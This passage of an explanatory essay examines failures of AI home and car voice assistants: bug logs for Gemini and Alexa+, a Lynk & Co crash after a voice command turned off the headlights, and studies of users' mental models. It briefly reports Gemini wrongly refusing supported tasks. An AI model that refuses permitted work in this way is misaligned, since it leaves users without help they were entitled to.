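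Google publishes its fixes in dated notes. It writes the notes with Gemini's help and warns that they may need correcting. The table shows some entries from Google (2026) and from an earlier set of notes.

| Date | What Google said it had improved |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Gemini less often replied that it could find no recent news |
| 2 March 2026 | "Turn off the kitchen" affected only lights, and "turn off all lights" only the current home |
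| 2 March 2026 | Gemini more reliably ran automations that users had created and started by voice |
| 28 April 2026 | Other smart-home commands interfered less with routines |
| 5 May 2026 | Gemini no longer mixed up AM and PM when setting alarms |
| 27 May 2026 | Gemini less often claimed that it could not do something it supported, such as controlling lights |
| 27 May 2026 | Apple Music played on Google's speakers again |

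The kitchen entry implies that the command had been switching off more than the lights. The entry about false refusals describes much the same failure as Tuohy's coffee routine, but in the other company's product.

More faults appeared over the summer. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google Is Fixing a Gemini Bug That Breaks Home Broadcasts* that in July Gemini was replying to people who asked it to broadcast a message to the other speakers in the house. In August, Google said it had fixed a fault that made speakers play the wrong playlists but did not explain the cause (Horne, 2026, *Google says it fixed the playlist bug driving Home users crazy*).

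Music requests failed again in November. *Gemini for Home is botching simple Spotify requests* (Steele, 2026) describes a user who asked for the Beatles' song "Yellow Submarine" and got an album called "Live in the Yellow Submarine". The user said that every music request that evening had failed, however simple or specific. Another user asked for Lana Del Rey and got another artist's song with her name in its title, then asked for songs by Lana Del Rey and again got another artist's song. A third had set alarms to play particular songs and now woke up to the wrong ones. Most of these complaints appeared within 24 hours, though one similar post was nearly a month old.

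On 25 November, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* (Keverenge, 2026) reported two more repairs. Gemini had occasionally lost track of the conversation, for example when someone turned off the living room lights and soon asked for them back on. It had also replied that nothing was playing when people asked it to stop the music.

### Is randomness to blame?

Tuohy asked Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, about the problem. He named two difficulties that the old "template matchers" did not have: the randomness of language models, and the need to compose each command to a device in exactly the right form.

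Experiments described earlier show both mechanisms at work, but other explanations were possible. In an earlier test, which Tangermann quotes in Futurism, Tuohy herself blamed underpowered hardware and what felt like a "surface-level integration" with her devices. The upgrade replaced the model, the software around it and the connections to other companies' services, so a fault that began with the upgrade could come from any of them.

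The pattern of a failure can help narrow down its cause. If the cause is sampling, the same request should sometimes work and sometimes fail within a short time, with nothing else changed. A request for a missing feature fails every time. A broken connection affects one device or service, and a faulty update tends to affect many homes from about the same date. The table applies these tests to the reported failures.

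| Reported failure | Pattern | Likely cause | Could sampling explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa cannot control the audio input on some older Echo speakers | Always fails | Amazon removed the feature | No |
| Google's speakers set duplicate timers | Follows the assistant's own spoken confirmation | Audio fault | No |
| Apple Music did not play on Google's speakers | One service affected | Connection between the two companies' systems | Very unlikely |
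| Alexa+ did not recognise the curtain | Failed for weeks, then worked | Device connection or an update | Unlikely |
| Gemini played the wrong songs in November | Failed all evening, in several homes | Shared change in the model or the music search | Unlikely |
| Gemini wrongly refused supported tasks | Happened less often after model updates | Language model | Possibly |
| Alexa+ got the Uber addresses wrong | Seen once | Unclear | Possibly |
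| Alexa+ did not run the coffee routine | Failed on some attempts, with different excuses | Unclear | Possibly |

The first two failures have the clearest explanations. Amazon emailed customers in October 2026 to say it had disabled voice control of the input (Keverenge, 2026, *Amazon is taking away this Alexa feature from Echo speakers*). The duplicate timers came from Gemini Live, Google's mode for longer conversations. The microphone picked up the assistant saying it had set a timer, and the software treated this as a new request. Google acknowledged the fault in September (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini on your Google Home talking to itself?*).

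Siri operated Wroclawski's curtain flawlessly throughout, so the curtain was working. A model that picked the wrong action at random would have got it right occasionally during those weeks. More likely, the software left the curtain off the device list it gave the model, or could not yet operate the curtain.

The timing of the complaints is the best clue to why users got the wrong songs. If requests had failed independently at random, complaints should have been spread over many days instead of bunched on one evening. The burst does not rule out random failures, because a popular post can prompt other people to report old problems. But one user saw every request fail that evening, and another got the wrong artist again after correcting the request, which also suggests a persistent fault. The language model could still be the cause, since an update could have made it consistently worse at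 separating artists from titles. The fault could also have been in the music search it relied on.

The changing excuses in the coffee routine are weaker evidence of randomness than they seem, even though the routine looks like the best example of it. A language model writes a new explanation each time, so it could explain a single fault, such as a lost connection to Bosch's servers, in several ways. The changing excuses may also lead the user to try a different repair each morning. To find the cause, someone would have to repeat the request many times in a row and examine the tool calls. If Alexa+ sent the same correct call every time and the machine sometimes rejected it, the connection would be at fault. If the call changed or was sometimes missing, the cause would be the model or a change in the information in its prompt.

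A language model can cause failures that are not random. Mitchell suggests that the broadcast fault arose because Gemini interprets requests more loosely than Google Assistant, which recognised the word "broadcast". If so, Gemini might treat "broadcast that dinner is ready" as conversation every time, and switching off sampling would not help. This is a guess, since Google had acknowledged the fault and promised a fix but had not explained the cause.

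Riedl's account therefore explains well why language models can be inconsistent, but it doesn't explain most of the failures in the table. Several would probably have happened with any new software that had to reproduce ten years of features and connections. In another example, according to PiunikaWeb, some users reported that Alexa+ could not read Kindle books aloud, a feature some people depend on for accessibility.

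### Why the companies gave up the old systems

According to Riedl, the companies want assistants that can chain services together, working out the steps of a task as they go. A template matcher could not do this. Dhruv Jain of the University of Michigan, whose research has found newer assistants less reliable, expects that the new technology will never be as accurate as the old on simple commands. He asks whether the wider range of abilities is worth the lost accuracy.

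The old technology was less reliable than Jain's description of it as "100 percent accurate" suggests. A template matcher may handle a correctly heard command the same way every time, but households also had to deal with misheard words, forgotten device names and faulty connections. Wroclawski had found the old Alexa so buggy that he started moving his smart home to other systems about two years before he tried Alexa+. Steele confirms that Google removed features from its old assistant in 2024 and 2025. Some users suspect that Google made the assistant worse on purpose, but that is speculation. Whatever the motive, people may judge Gemini differently depending on whether they compare it with the Google Assistant of 2022 or that of 2026.

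Apple held its new assistant back for longer. It announced a rebuilt Siri in 2024 but had still not released its full capabilities by February 2026 because of concerns about performance, according to Gizmodo. In January 2026, Apple reached a deal with Google to use Gemini to help power it. The delay let Apple's customers keep using the commands they had learned. The old Siri could do less, but Tuohy found that it would generally turn on the lights for anyone who used their exact name.

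### How often the assistants fail

A review or forum post can show that a failure happens, but not how often. Annoyed users are more likely to post than users whose devices work. Reviewers test more features than most households use, and Wroclawski has over 70 connected devices.

Complaints are especially hard to interpret because these assistants have so many users. Suppose 100 million people each make ten requests a day and the assistant gets 99.9% of them right. It would still fail a million times a day, enough to fill forums with complaints. At 90% it would fail 100 million times a day, and the forums might look much the same.

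The companies' own figures are not enough to answer the question. Amazon (2026) said in October that hundreds of millions of customers were using the new Alexa and talking to it two to three times more. This suggests that many people find it useful, but it doesn't measure how often Alexa does what they ask. People also talk more when they have to repeat themselves, and a long chat about dinner counts as more talking even if Alexa fails to turn on the kitchen light. Google said in the entries quoted above that some errors had become less common, but it did not give numbers.

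Grush's article included a reader poll on what people planned to do when Google Assistant shuts down. Six chose Gemini and eight planned to move to another company's platform, but the poll had only 29 votes, ten of them from people with no Google devices. Jain's remarks are more informative because they come from research. He told Tuohy that people like talking to the new assistants, although the new assistants do not work as well as the old ones. In the remarks quoted, he does not say how large the difference is.

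To measure a failure rate, researchers would need to record every request in a sample of homes and check what the devices did. Google added thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to its smart displays in May 2026, but these record only the opinions of people who choose to press them. A user who hears "done" may well press thumbs up before checking what the device did.

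## The voice command that switched off a car's headlights

Misunderstanding a request can be more dangerous for a car's assistant than for a smart speaker, because the car's assistant can sometimes control equipment that the driver needs to stay on the road. In the early hours of 25 February 2026, someone in a Lynk & Co Z20 on an unlit highway in China asked the car to turn off its reading lights, the small lamps in the cabin. The headlights went out too, and the car hit a guardrail. Lynk & Co belongs to the Chinese carmaker Geely, and the Z20 is a compact electric SUV that went on sale in late 2024.

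### What the company confirmed and what others reported

Ismail (2026), in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, notes that the evidence is unusually good for a case like this, because there is dashcam video of the crash and the manufacturer has acknowledged the incident. On 26 February, Mu Jun, a sales executive at Lynk & Co, confirmed on Weibo that a voice command had mistakenly switched off the headlights of a moving Z20. According to Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving*, Mu apologised and said the company had already sent out a software update.

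The other details come from the owner, the video and the press. In the accounts of Mu's post, the company does not confirm the exact words of the command, explain how the software misread them, or say why the occupants could not turn the lights back on. According to the owner, as reported in Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026), the command was "turn off the reading light" and attempts to switch the headlights back on failed before the crash. Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese news service, said there were no reports of injuries.

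Most reports say the driver gave the command, but Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) says a passenger did. Another Internet Info Agency report words the command differently, as "turn off all reading lights". This would make the error easier to understand, because the software would only have had to drop the word "reading" to get "all lights".

Accounts of the attempts to restore the lights also differ. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* says the assistant replied that the "operation could not be completed", while Internet Info Agency reported that the assistant did not respond to repeated attempts to wake it. The two accounts may describe different attempts.

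### Did a language model interpret the request?

Nobody has publicly established whether a language model switched off the Z20's headlights. CleanTechnica's *Cars Shouldn’t Control Critical Safety Systems With Chatbots* blames a "chatbot" and calls AI an "unpredictable probability engine", but gives no source for what software the car used. Geely had announced in February 2025 that it would use the language model DeepSeek R1 to train its own vehicle-control model, partly to interpret vague commands, according to SMM's *Geely announces deep integration of in house developed Xingrui DeepSeek R1 AI*. This makes a language model plausible, but no report of the crash connects Geely's model with the Z20.

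The error alone does not show whether the assistant used a language model or templates. A language model could have written a tool call for the wrong group of lamps. A template-based assistant could have matched the request to a stored sentence for turning off lights, failed to identify which lights, and defaulted to all of them.

Random sampling is a less likely explanation. Owners told Gasgoo that they had noticed the flaw long before the crash, and owners of other brands switched off their own headlights with a similar command. This suggests that the fault was reproducible, like device B's one bad phrase in the earlier example. If so, some owners had already found this part of the error boundary, though apparently not the people in the Z20.

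### One spoken channel for every lamp

In an older car, the reading lamp's button is usually next to the lamp, and the headlight switch is on the dashboard or a stalk by the steering wheel. Someone fumbling for the reading lamp may press the wrong ceiling button, but this cannot turn off the headlights.

Gasgoo explains that a headlight switch used to close an electrical circuit, but in many newer cars a central computer controls the headlights, windows and air conditioning. The voice assistant also sends commands to that computer, so in principle it can adjust anything the computer controls.

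Let $R(u)$ be the set of devices that an input $u$ can affect. Then

$$R(\text{reading-lamp button}) = \{\text{reading lamp}\}$$

$$R(\text{voice}) = \{\text{reading lamp, headlights, windows, air conditioning}, \dots\}$$

If the car misinterprets an input, the error can affect anything in $R(u)$ but nothing outside it. A button has a small $R(u)$, even if it only sends a signal to the computer, because it always sends the same signal. The Airbus knob had a similar weakness on a smaller scale because it could set either an angle or a vertical speed.

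The driver's mental model probably did not include this change. People who ask for a reading lamp are thinking about that lamp, and they have learned from years of using separate switches that the worst a mistake can do is leave it on, so they have no reason to check first whether they could manage without headlights.

### How "all lights" gets past a block on "headlights"

Many carmakers had foreseen that a driver might switch off the headlights by voice, and had blocked commands that named them. Ismail cites reports from the electric-car site CnEVPost that owners who tested their cars mostly could not turn off the headlights this way, but that broader commands about "all lights" worked on some models.

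The makers have not published their software, but a simple design would produce this result. Suppose the software first works out which lamps the person means, which we can call the target, and then refuses the request if the car is moving and

$$\text{target} = \text{headlights}$$

"Turn off all lights" passes this check because its target is "all lights". Only afterwards does the software expand that target into a list of lamps, which includes the headlights. A safer check comes after the expansion and asks whether

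$$\text{headlights} \in \text{target}$$

The table shows how the two checks would treat four requests in a moving car.

| Request | How the software interprets it | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn off the headlights" | Headlights | Refuses | Refuses |
| "Turn off all lights" | All lights | Headlights go out | Headlights stay on |
| "Turn off the reading lights" | All lights, by mistake | Headlights go out | Headlights stay on |
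| "Turn off the reading lights" | Reading lights | Only the reading lights go out | Only the reading lights go out |

The case in the third row resembles the Z20 crash, although it is not known whether the Z20 had any block. The second check works in that case because it does not depend on the software understanding the person. It is an interlock, a fixed rule that blocks an action under stated conditions, whatever the command.

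The first check also gives the driver a wrong mental model, because it blocks only one kind of sentence. Someone who tries "turn off the headlights" and gets a refusal will reasonably conclude that the car protects its headlights from voice commands in general.

### Getting the lights back

After a voice command switched off the headlights, the people in the car naturally tried another to turn them back on, but this relied on the assistant that had just failed. If a request and reply take five seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels nearly 140 metres in the dark in that time. Each attempt also left less time to try anything else.

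CleanTechnica says that the Z20 had no physical headlight stalk, again without giving a source. Owners of the brand's cars told Gasgoo that they forced the lights on by pulling and holding the high-beam lever, so at least some of the brand's cars had a lever that could help. According to Gasgoo, they still had to restart the system to get the lights working normally. If the Z20 had the same fault, the problem may have been in the software that controls the lights and not only in the speech recognition. Any button that depended on that software might then have failed too.

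A workaround helps only drivers who know about it. Lei Wen, a lawyer interviewed by Gasgoo, said that a carmaker could bear full liability if it hid the physical controls or designed them unreasonably and did not explain them. A complete manual and proper warnings might reduce that liability, but they would probably do less to help a frightened driver who has to remember the instructions at highway speed.

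### Six brands and the same request

After the crash, drivers across China tested whether their own cars would switch off the headlights on command. Internet Info Agency compared the results with what the companies' customer-service staff said.

| Brand | Turning off the headlights by voice | What customer service said |
|---|---|---|
| Lynk & Co (Z20) | Happened by mistake while driving, before the update | – |
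| Zeekr | "Turn off all lights" worked while driving | Normally works only in Park |
| Deepal (S05) | "Turn off all lights" worked while driving | What the car actually does takes precedence |
| XPeng | Worked only through shortcuts that the owner had set up | Drivers must turn off low beams by hand |
| Tesla | Car told the driver to park first | – |
| Xiaomi | Worked only in Park | – |

Zeekr's answer contradicts how its cars behaved, as we would expect if a block covered the specific command but missed the broad one. Deepal's answer was of no use to owners unless they tried the command themselves. XPeng's approach has the advantage that the owner chose the phrase and should know what it does, though another driver of the same car may not.

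These tests were informal, and the owners may have used different wording and software versions. A result for one model also may not hold for the whole brand. Gasgoo reports that some other Lynk & Co models refused to turn off their lights in Drive. Zeekr and Lynk & Co are both Geely brands, so drivers could not assume that cars from the same group had the same safeguards.

The differences do not seem to depend on whether the cars used language models. Deepal had added DeepSeek's technology to its cars in March 2025, according to Gasgoo's *DEEPAL rolls out DEEPAL OS 3.0 OTA update with DeepSeek AI improvements* (2025). Tesla's Chinese terms of use for its voice assistant (2025) list a language model called Doubao for voice commands such as navigation and temperature control. It is unclear whether either model handled the headlight requests, but Tesla's restriction shows that a carmaker can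 offer a language model and still keep it from switching off the headlights.

Tesla and Xiaomi had restricted what a misheard command could do, and they had not needed to wait for voice recognition to mature. This also weakens a defence of Lynk & Co from Zhang Xiang of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association, who told Global Times that the incident belonged to a stage in the development of smart cars and was not a failure of product quality. Zhang expects voice recognition to need another five to ten years or longer to mature, which may be right.

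### The update and the missing recall

Since the update, drivers of a moving Z20 can turn off the headlights only by hand. If the rule works as Mu described it, it blocks the voice command however the driver phrases it, including as "all lights". As worded, the rule does not cover a car that has stopped in an unlit lane, but Xiaomi's requirement that the car be in Park would. Mu also did not say whether "by hand" means a physical switch or a button on the touchscreen, or whether the assistant can now turn the lights back on.

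Zeekr changed how its software interprets vague commands and began reviewing safety-related functions across its range, according to Internet Info Agency. If it changed only the interpretation, an unforeseen phrase could still switch off the headlights.

CleanTechnica argues that the assistant should never have had access to the headlights, under the security principle that a program should get only the access it needs. This is a good argument against letting the assistant turn them off while the car is moving. But turning headlights on is rarely dangerous, so a carmaker could allow that by voice and still block the command to turn them off.

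Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) reported on 2 March that Lynk & Co had not formally recalled the Z20, although some experts argued that it should have. No regulator appears to have published an investigation since. In August 2026, Lynk & Co announced a recall of other models for faulty lidar, a laser sensor for driver assistance (IT之家's *领克回应主动召回领克900等车型*, 2026).

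A company can issue a formal recall and still repair the cars remotely. OECD's *Nio Recalls Over 246,000 EVs Due to AI-Related Software Malfunction* (2026) describes a recall over screens that could go blank, a fault Nio planned to fix partly through remote updates. A recall can also cover a control that works but is hard to find. Internet Info Agency's *Geely Recalls 92,658 Zeekr 007 and Zeekr X* (2026) reports that Geely recalled the cars in August 2026 because their emergency door handles were almost the same colour as the trim around them. By comparison, headlights that went out on a misheard command and would not come back on when asked seem serious enough for a recall. Owners learned from the lidar notice which cars had the fault, what had caused it and how the car would behave until the repair. A similar notice for the headlights would have helped Z20 owners correct their mental models.

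### China's draft rule on physical controls

On 12 February, 13 days before the crash, China's industry ministry had already published a draft rule on physical controls. The draft revises a national standard on car controls and their symbols. According to Internet Info Agency, its aims include letting drivers operate important functions without looking and reducing their reliance on screens.

By August, the draft required physical controls for 19 functions and was planned to take effect in July 2027, according to Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026). The same article cites simulated tests by Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, in which drivers took an average of 1.2 seconds to switch on the hazard lights with a button and 4.7 seconds with a touchscreen. At 100 km/h, a car travels almost 100 metres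 in those extra 3.5 seconds. CHIP Online's *Çin'den otomobiller için yeni kural* (2026) reported that the rule was still in preparation in mid-September.

It is unclear whether the rule would cover ordinary headlights. *实体按键回来了？* (2026), from the car blog 川雨玩车, lists about ten of the 19 functions, including gear selection, indicators, wipers and the horn, but not headlights. CHIP Online mentions the high beam. GoAuto's *China to mandate physical buttons* (2026) refers to "lighting" but gives indicators and hazard lights as examples.

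Even if headlights are on the list, the reported requirements would not stop a voice assistant from turning them off. According to the blog, carmakers may still offer the functions on a screen if they also provide a physical control, and none of these reports mentions a limit on voice commands. A headlight switch would therefore not have prevented the Z20's lights from going out, but it could have given the driver a faster way to turn them back on, provided it did not depend on the software that had failed.

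## How people judge where a learned controller will fail

Some Lynk & Co owners knew before the Z20 crash that a voice command could turn off their headlights, but the people in the Z20 apparently did not. They could hardly have tried every command in advance. Anyone who uses a learned controller has the same problem, because they see it handle a few requests and have to guess how it will handle the rest.

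We expect a person who can do a hard task to be able to do easier ones, and we are usually right. Someone who can do long division, for example, can also add. Language models often don't fit this pattern. One reviewer got Alexa+ to build a motion-triggered lighting routine from a spoken request, but another could not get it to run an existing coffee routine.

### What people infer from one answer

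*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports an early large-scale measurement of these guesses. Online participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and gave a new estimate. Each participant did this for 15 pairs of questions. The survey collected 18,972 responses, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks that covered subjects from law to logic puzzles.

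For most randomly chosen pairs, seeing the answer did not change people's estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change them, and used more of these pairs in later rounds. BERT could partly predict which new pairs changed people's estimates. Given one pair that had changed them and one that had not, it correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for predictions based only on whether the model's answer was correct.

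Wrong answers seem to change people's expectations more than right ones. For 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. In one example, a wrong answer to an easy question about colour affects what people expect on a hard chemistry question, while a correct answer hardly affects it.

It is sensible to expect a person who answers one question correctly to get a similar or easier one right, but the same expectation can fail for a model with uneven abilities. Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a soccer match, then failed on an almost identically worded question. In both cases, seeing the first answer had made people more confident that the second would be correct.

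### Can a more capable model do worse?

People use a model where they expect it to succeed, so its success rate depends on their expectations as well as its abilities. If $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of requests to model $f$ that are of type $x$, and $t$ is 1 when the model handles that request correctly and 0 otherwise, the success rate is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

Vafa and colleagues give the example of one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If people realise that the first model is limited and use it only for arithmetic, it will always be right. If they assume the second can do all mathematics and use it equally for all three subjects, it will be right two-thirds of the time, although it can do everything the first can and more. Users of the second model get right answers in one extra subject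 and wrong answers in another, so they are worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

The researchers then compared eight models, of which GPT-4 was the most capable. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer costs $\alpha$. It makes sense to rely on the model only if the chance $b$ that it is right satisfies

$$b \geq \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

This threshold is 50% when $\alpha = 1$ and 99% when $\alpha = 99$. For each question, a model scored $b$ if its answer was right and $\alpha(1-b)$ if it was wrong, where $b$ was BERT's estimate of people's confidence. The researchers divided the total by the highest possible total, so a model got a final score of 1 if people's expectations matched its answers perfectly.

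| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose for them, because people trust them too much.

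I think the table is weak evidence for this. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers, not on how many there were. If one model got 10 questions in 100 wrong and another got 50 wrong, and people were 60% confident in the wrong answers in both cases, the two models would score about the same, but the second would mislead people far more often. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is also only 0.013, based on 500 pairs of questions, so it could be noise.

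Based on the scores, people would have been about 60% confident in both models' wrong answers, so they would not have expected the errors, even from the better model.

The models in this comparison are now old, and people may have since learned more about what language models can do. Newer models might help if they could warn users about requests they are likely to get wrong. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models can predict their own success. All of them were overconfident, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, except among Claude models. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. An assistant's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for the user's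 knowledge of its limits.

### Learning an error boundary

People who use a system repeatedly can learn from its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues studied this with a game in which Amazon Mechanical Turk workers inspected objects on an assembly line. For each object, an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label it defective. Workers could accept the recommendation or press "compute" to get the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for pressing "compute".

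Workers could not tell on their own which objects were defective, because the researchers had generated the rule for defects at random. They could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong. With these payoffs, $\alpha$ is 4, so a worker should accept Marvin's recommendation only if it is at least 80% likely to be right.

Each version of the game had 25 workers. In a simple version, Marvin might fail on red squares, and in a more complex one it might also fail on small circles. Workers scored higher when the error boundary was simpler. Their scores also generally fell as the objects gained visible features, because each mistake then had more possible explanations.

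One worker's record shows how this learning can go wrong. Marvin always failed on small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles, but then lost money on small blue ones. The worker learned to override Marvin on those too, made another mistake on a small red one, and then realised that colour did not matter. Most of the mistakes came before round 45. The worker made them even though the boundary involved only two features, the failures were consistent, and the result of every decision was visible immediately.

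Bansal and colleagues also report that people build better mental models when errors are not random. Their payoffs show why this matters. Suppose Marvin is right 90% of the time and always fails on one recognisable tenth of the objects. A worker who has learned this accepts the other recommendations and earns an average of 3.6 cents per object. If the errors are random, the worker can do no better than accept everything and earn

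$$0.9 \times 4 - 0.1 \times 16 = 2 \text{ cents}$$

At 80% accuracy, the regular Marvin is still worth 3.2 cents per object to a worker who knows its error boundary, but the random one is worth nothing.

The study probably makes learning look easier than it is, because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who were not trying. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) noted that few earlier studies had compared different patterns of AI errors.

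### What this predicts for home assistants

These results suggest that households will quickly learn about failures that depend on one obvious feature. If an assistant never operates the kitchen curtain, people will notice and use the switch. They will have more trouble if the assistant fails only when they name two devices and one is already on. They might blame the room or their wording, much as the worker blamed the colour red. If the assistant samples its answers at random, its failures may not follow any rule.

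Users will also learn less when they get no feedback. Marvin's workers always found out whether they had been right, but someone who hears "done" may never learn that a command failed. If people react to device failures as they did to wrong quiz answers, one failure may discourage them from making a whole group of similar requests, including some that would have worked.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may work better with people than a more capable one that is harder to understand. In the study it describes, people who understood an AI's faults were better at choosing when to use it. An assistant that controls only lamps, but always does so correctly, could therefore be more useful for lamps than one that attempts everything, though it wouldn't help someone who wants to create a routine by describing it in a sentence.

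All of this extrapolates from studies that used quiz questions, coloured shapes and a computer game. People at home have more at stake and much more time to learn. Research on drivers better covers both the higher stakes and the longer learning time.

### Six months with adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows down for a vehicle ahead. Its speed and distance control usually follows hand-written rules, although the software that detects other vehicles may be learned. An owner may rarely encounter its limits. For example, it may not detect a stopped car or a motorcycle riding near the edge of the lane.

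*An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) followed people who had recently bought their first car with this system. The study was for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity. Thirty-seven owners took the same test six times over about six months. It had 20 true-or-false questions, each with a confidence rating, and three traffic situations in which they predicted what the car would do.

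| | Start | After 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 68.6% | 74.9% |
| Questions on what the system does | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| Questions on its limits | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Confidence | 70.6% | 84.1% |

Only the increase in confidence was statistically clear. The gains in the overall score and on the system's limits could have been due to chance ($p = 0.08$ and $0.07$). The confidence and score percentages are not directly comparable, because an owner with no confidence in any answer would still get 25% on the confidence scale.

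The researchers also sorted the 37 owners into four groups by their final scores and confidence. Twelve were confident but got a third of the answers wrong. Their average score had fallen slightly since the start, while their confidence had risen by 18.5 points. This comparison is partly circular, because a group chosen for low final scores and high final confidence will tend to show little improvement in score and a rise in confidence. It is still worrying that a third of the owners were in this group after six months.

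Carney and colleagues describe an earlier study that helps explain the slow progress. Fifteen drivers new to adaptive cruise control drove the same route ten times over two months. Their understanding improved quickly at first and levelled off after the fifth drive, about 115 miles in. They seemed less aware of limits they had not encountered.

### Expectations people bring with them

Drivers also have expectations before they use a system. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, put 16 drivers on a public highway near Gothenburg in a Volvo with two kinds of automation. The first, Volvo's Pilot Assist, helped with speed and steering while the driver stayed responsible. The second was described as letting the driver stop supervising on certain stretches of road, but a person hidden in the back seat was driving, so this mode was neither rule-based nor learned. The experiment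 can show how people understood the description of an automated mode, but not how they cope with the mistakes of a real one.

The researchers counted 64 errors. Five drivers made 37 of them by doing something wrong or unnecessary, such as trying to start the self-driving mode where it was unavailable. Another 25 errors, made by eight drivers, were mode confusion. Some drivers let go of the wheel with Pilot Assist on, while others kept watching the road and holding the wheel in the self-driving mode, which did not require it. In the last two errors, drivers failed to take back control properly when asked.

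The drivers had received detailed instructions, but several relied on other sources. One wanted to use the self-driving mode in the city after reading that it worked well there. Others treated the new systems like the cruise control in their own cars. Novakazi and colleagues conclude that such preconceptions were a major cause of the errors. They had to choose one main cause for each error from recordings and interviews, so their count of causes relies a good deal on judgement.

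Novakazi (2025), in *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*, reached a similar conclusion from four studies: a survey of about 2,000 drivers in four countries, a seven-month study of 132 cars with 12 follow-up interviews, and two road experiments with 20 and 16 drivers. The last was the Gothenburg experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence. People judged new systems against earlier ones, and often used driver assistance in conditions it was not designed for. They also thought a system was more capable when it required less of them. A smooth voice assistant that never asks questions could seem more capable for the same reason.

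Even owners can be wrong about basic features. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors, Ford or Nissan vehicles with partial automation. Most owners in each of the four groups believed their system kept steering support on while they steered within the lane. At the time, only the Ford and Nissan systems did.

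### Not knowing what the car has

Some drivers don't know that their car has a driver-assistance system. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners of recent cars that, according to a Consumer Reports catalogue, came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. Yet 17.1% of the owners said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping, which steers the car back towards its lane. A driver who doesn't know the car has lane keeping could be startled when the wheel moves by itself.

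Owners were slightly more confident about lane keeping, although they were wrong about it more often. People who had owned their car longer were also more confident, but not detectably more accurate. Owners who were wrong and unsure often said they had never tried the system or had received no information about it, while those who were right and sure often said they had used it.

Every car on the list should have had both systems, so the survey could detect only people who didn't know about a system their car had. It could not detect people who believed their car had a feature it lacked, which is probably the more dangerous mistake. The catalogue may also be wrong about some cars. The results concern whether people know a system exists, so they apply equally to learned and rule-based systems.

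### What Tesla drivers learned

Of these systems, Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta is the closest to a learned controller because it used neural networks to interpret camera images. It steered, braked and made turns on city streets under the driver's supervision. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers, 82% of whom had used both this system and the simpler Autopilot. The researchers recruited them through online Tesla communities, and 91% were men and 30% were engineers, so the drivers were probably more interested in the technology than most owners.

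Many drivers had learned the system's limits place by place, which is much more cautious than assuming that success on one road means success on the next. One driver tested each new version on the same stretches of road and avoided those where it repeatedly did something bad. Others turned it off in unfamiliar areas. Another used it elsewhere but kept it "on a very short leash" in crowded parts of New York, where they thought it might cope but had not tested it enough to feel comfortable.

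Drivers could learn nothing from some failures. They described the system handing back control for no reason they could see, or swerving on an empty road. One driver's car braked suddenly from 80 to about 40 miles an hour in perfect weather, and the driver stopped using the system for about a month. These accounts don't show whether the cause was random or was regular but hidden from the driver, or whether the fault was in the learned parts or in hand-written code.

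Physical danger makes learning harder still. Marvin's workers could test their theories for 16 cents, but a driver who fears that the car will turn into oncoming traffic takes over before finding out whether it would. One driver said that finding out could mean "an accident". Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some of these interventions may have been unnecessary. The driver remembers a near miss, but the car might have stopped by itself.

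### Does experience correct wrong expectations?

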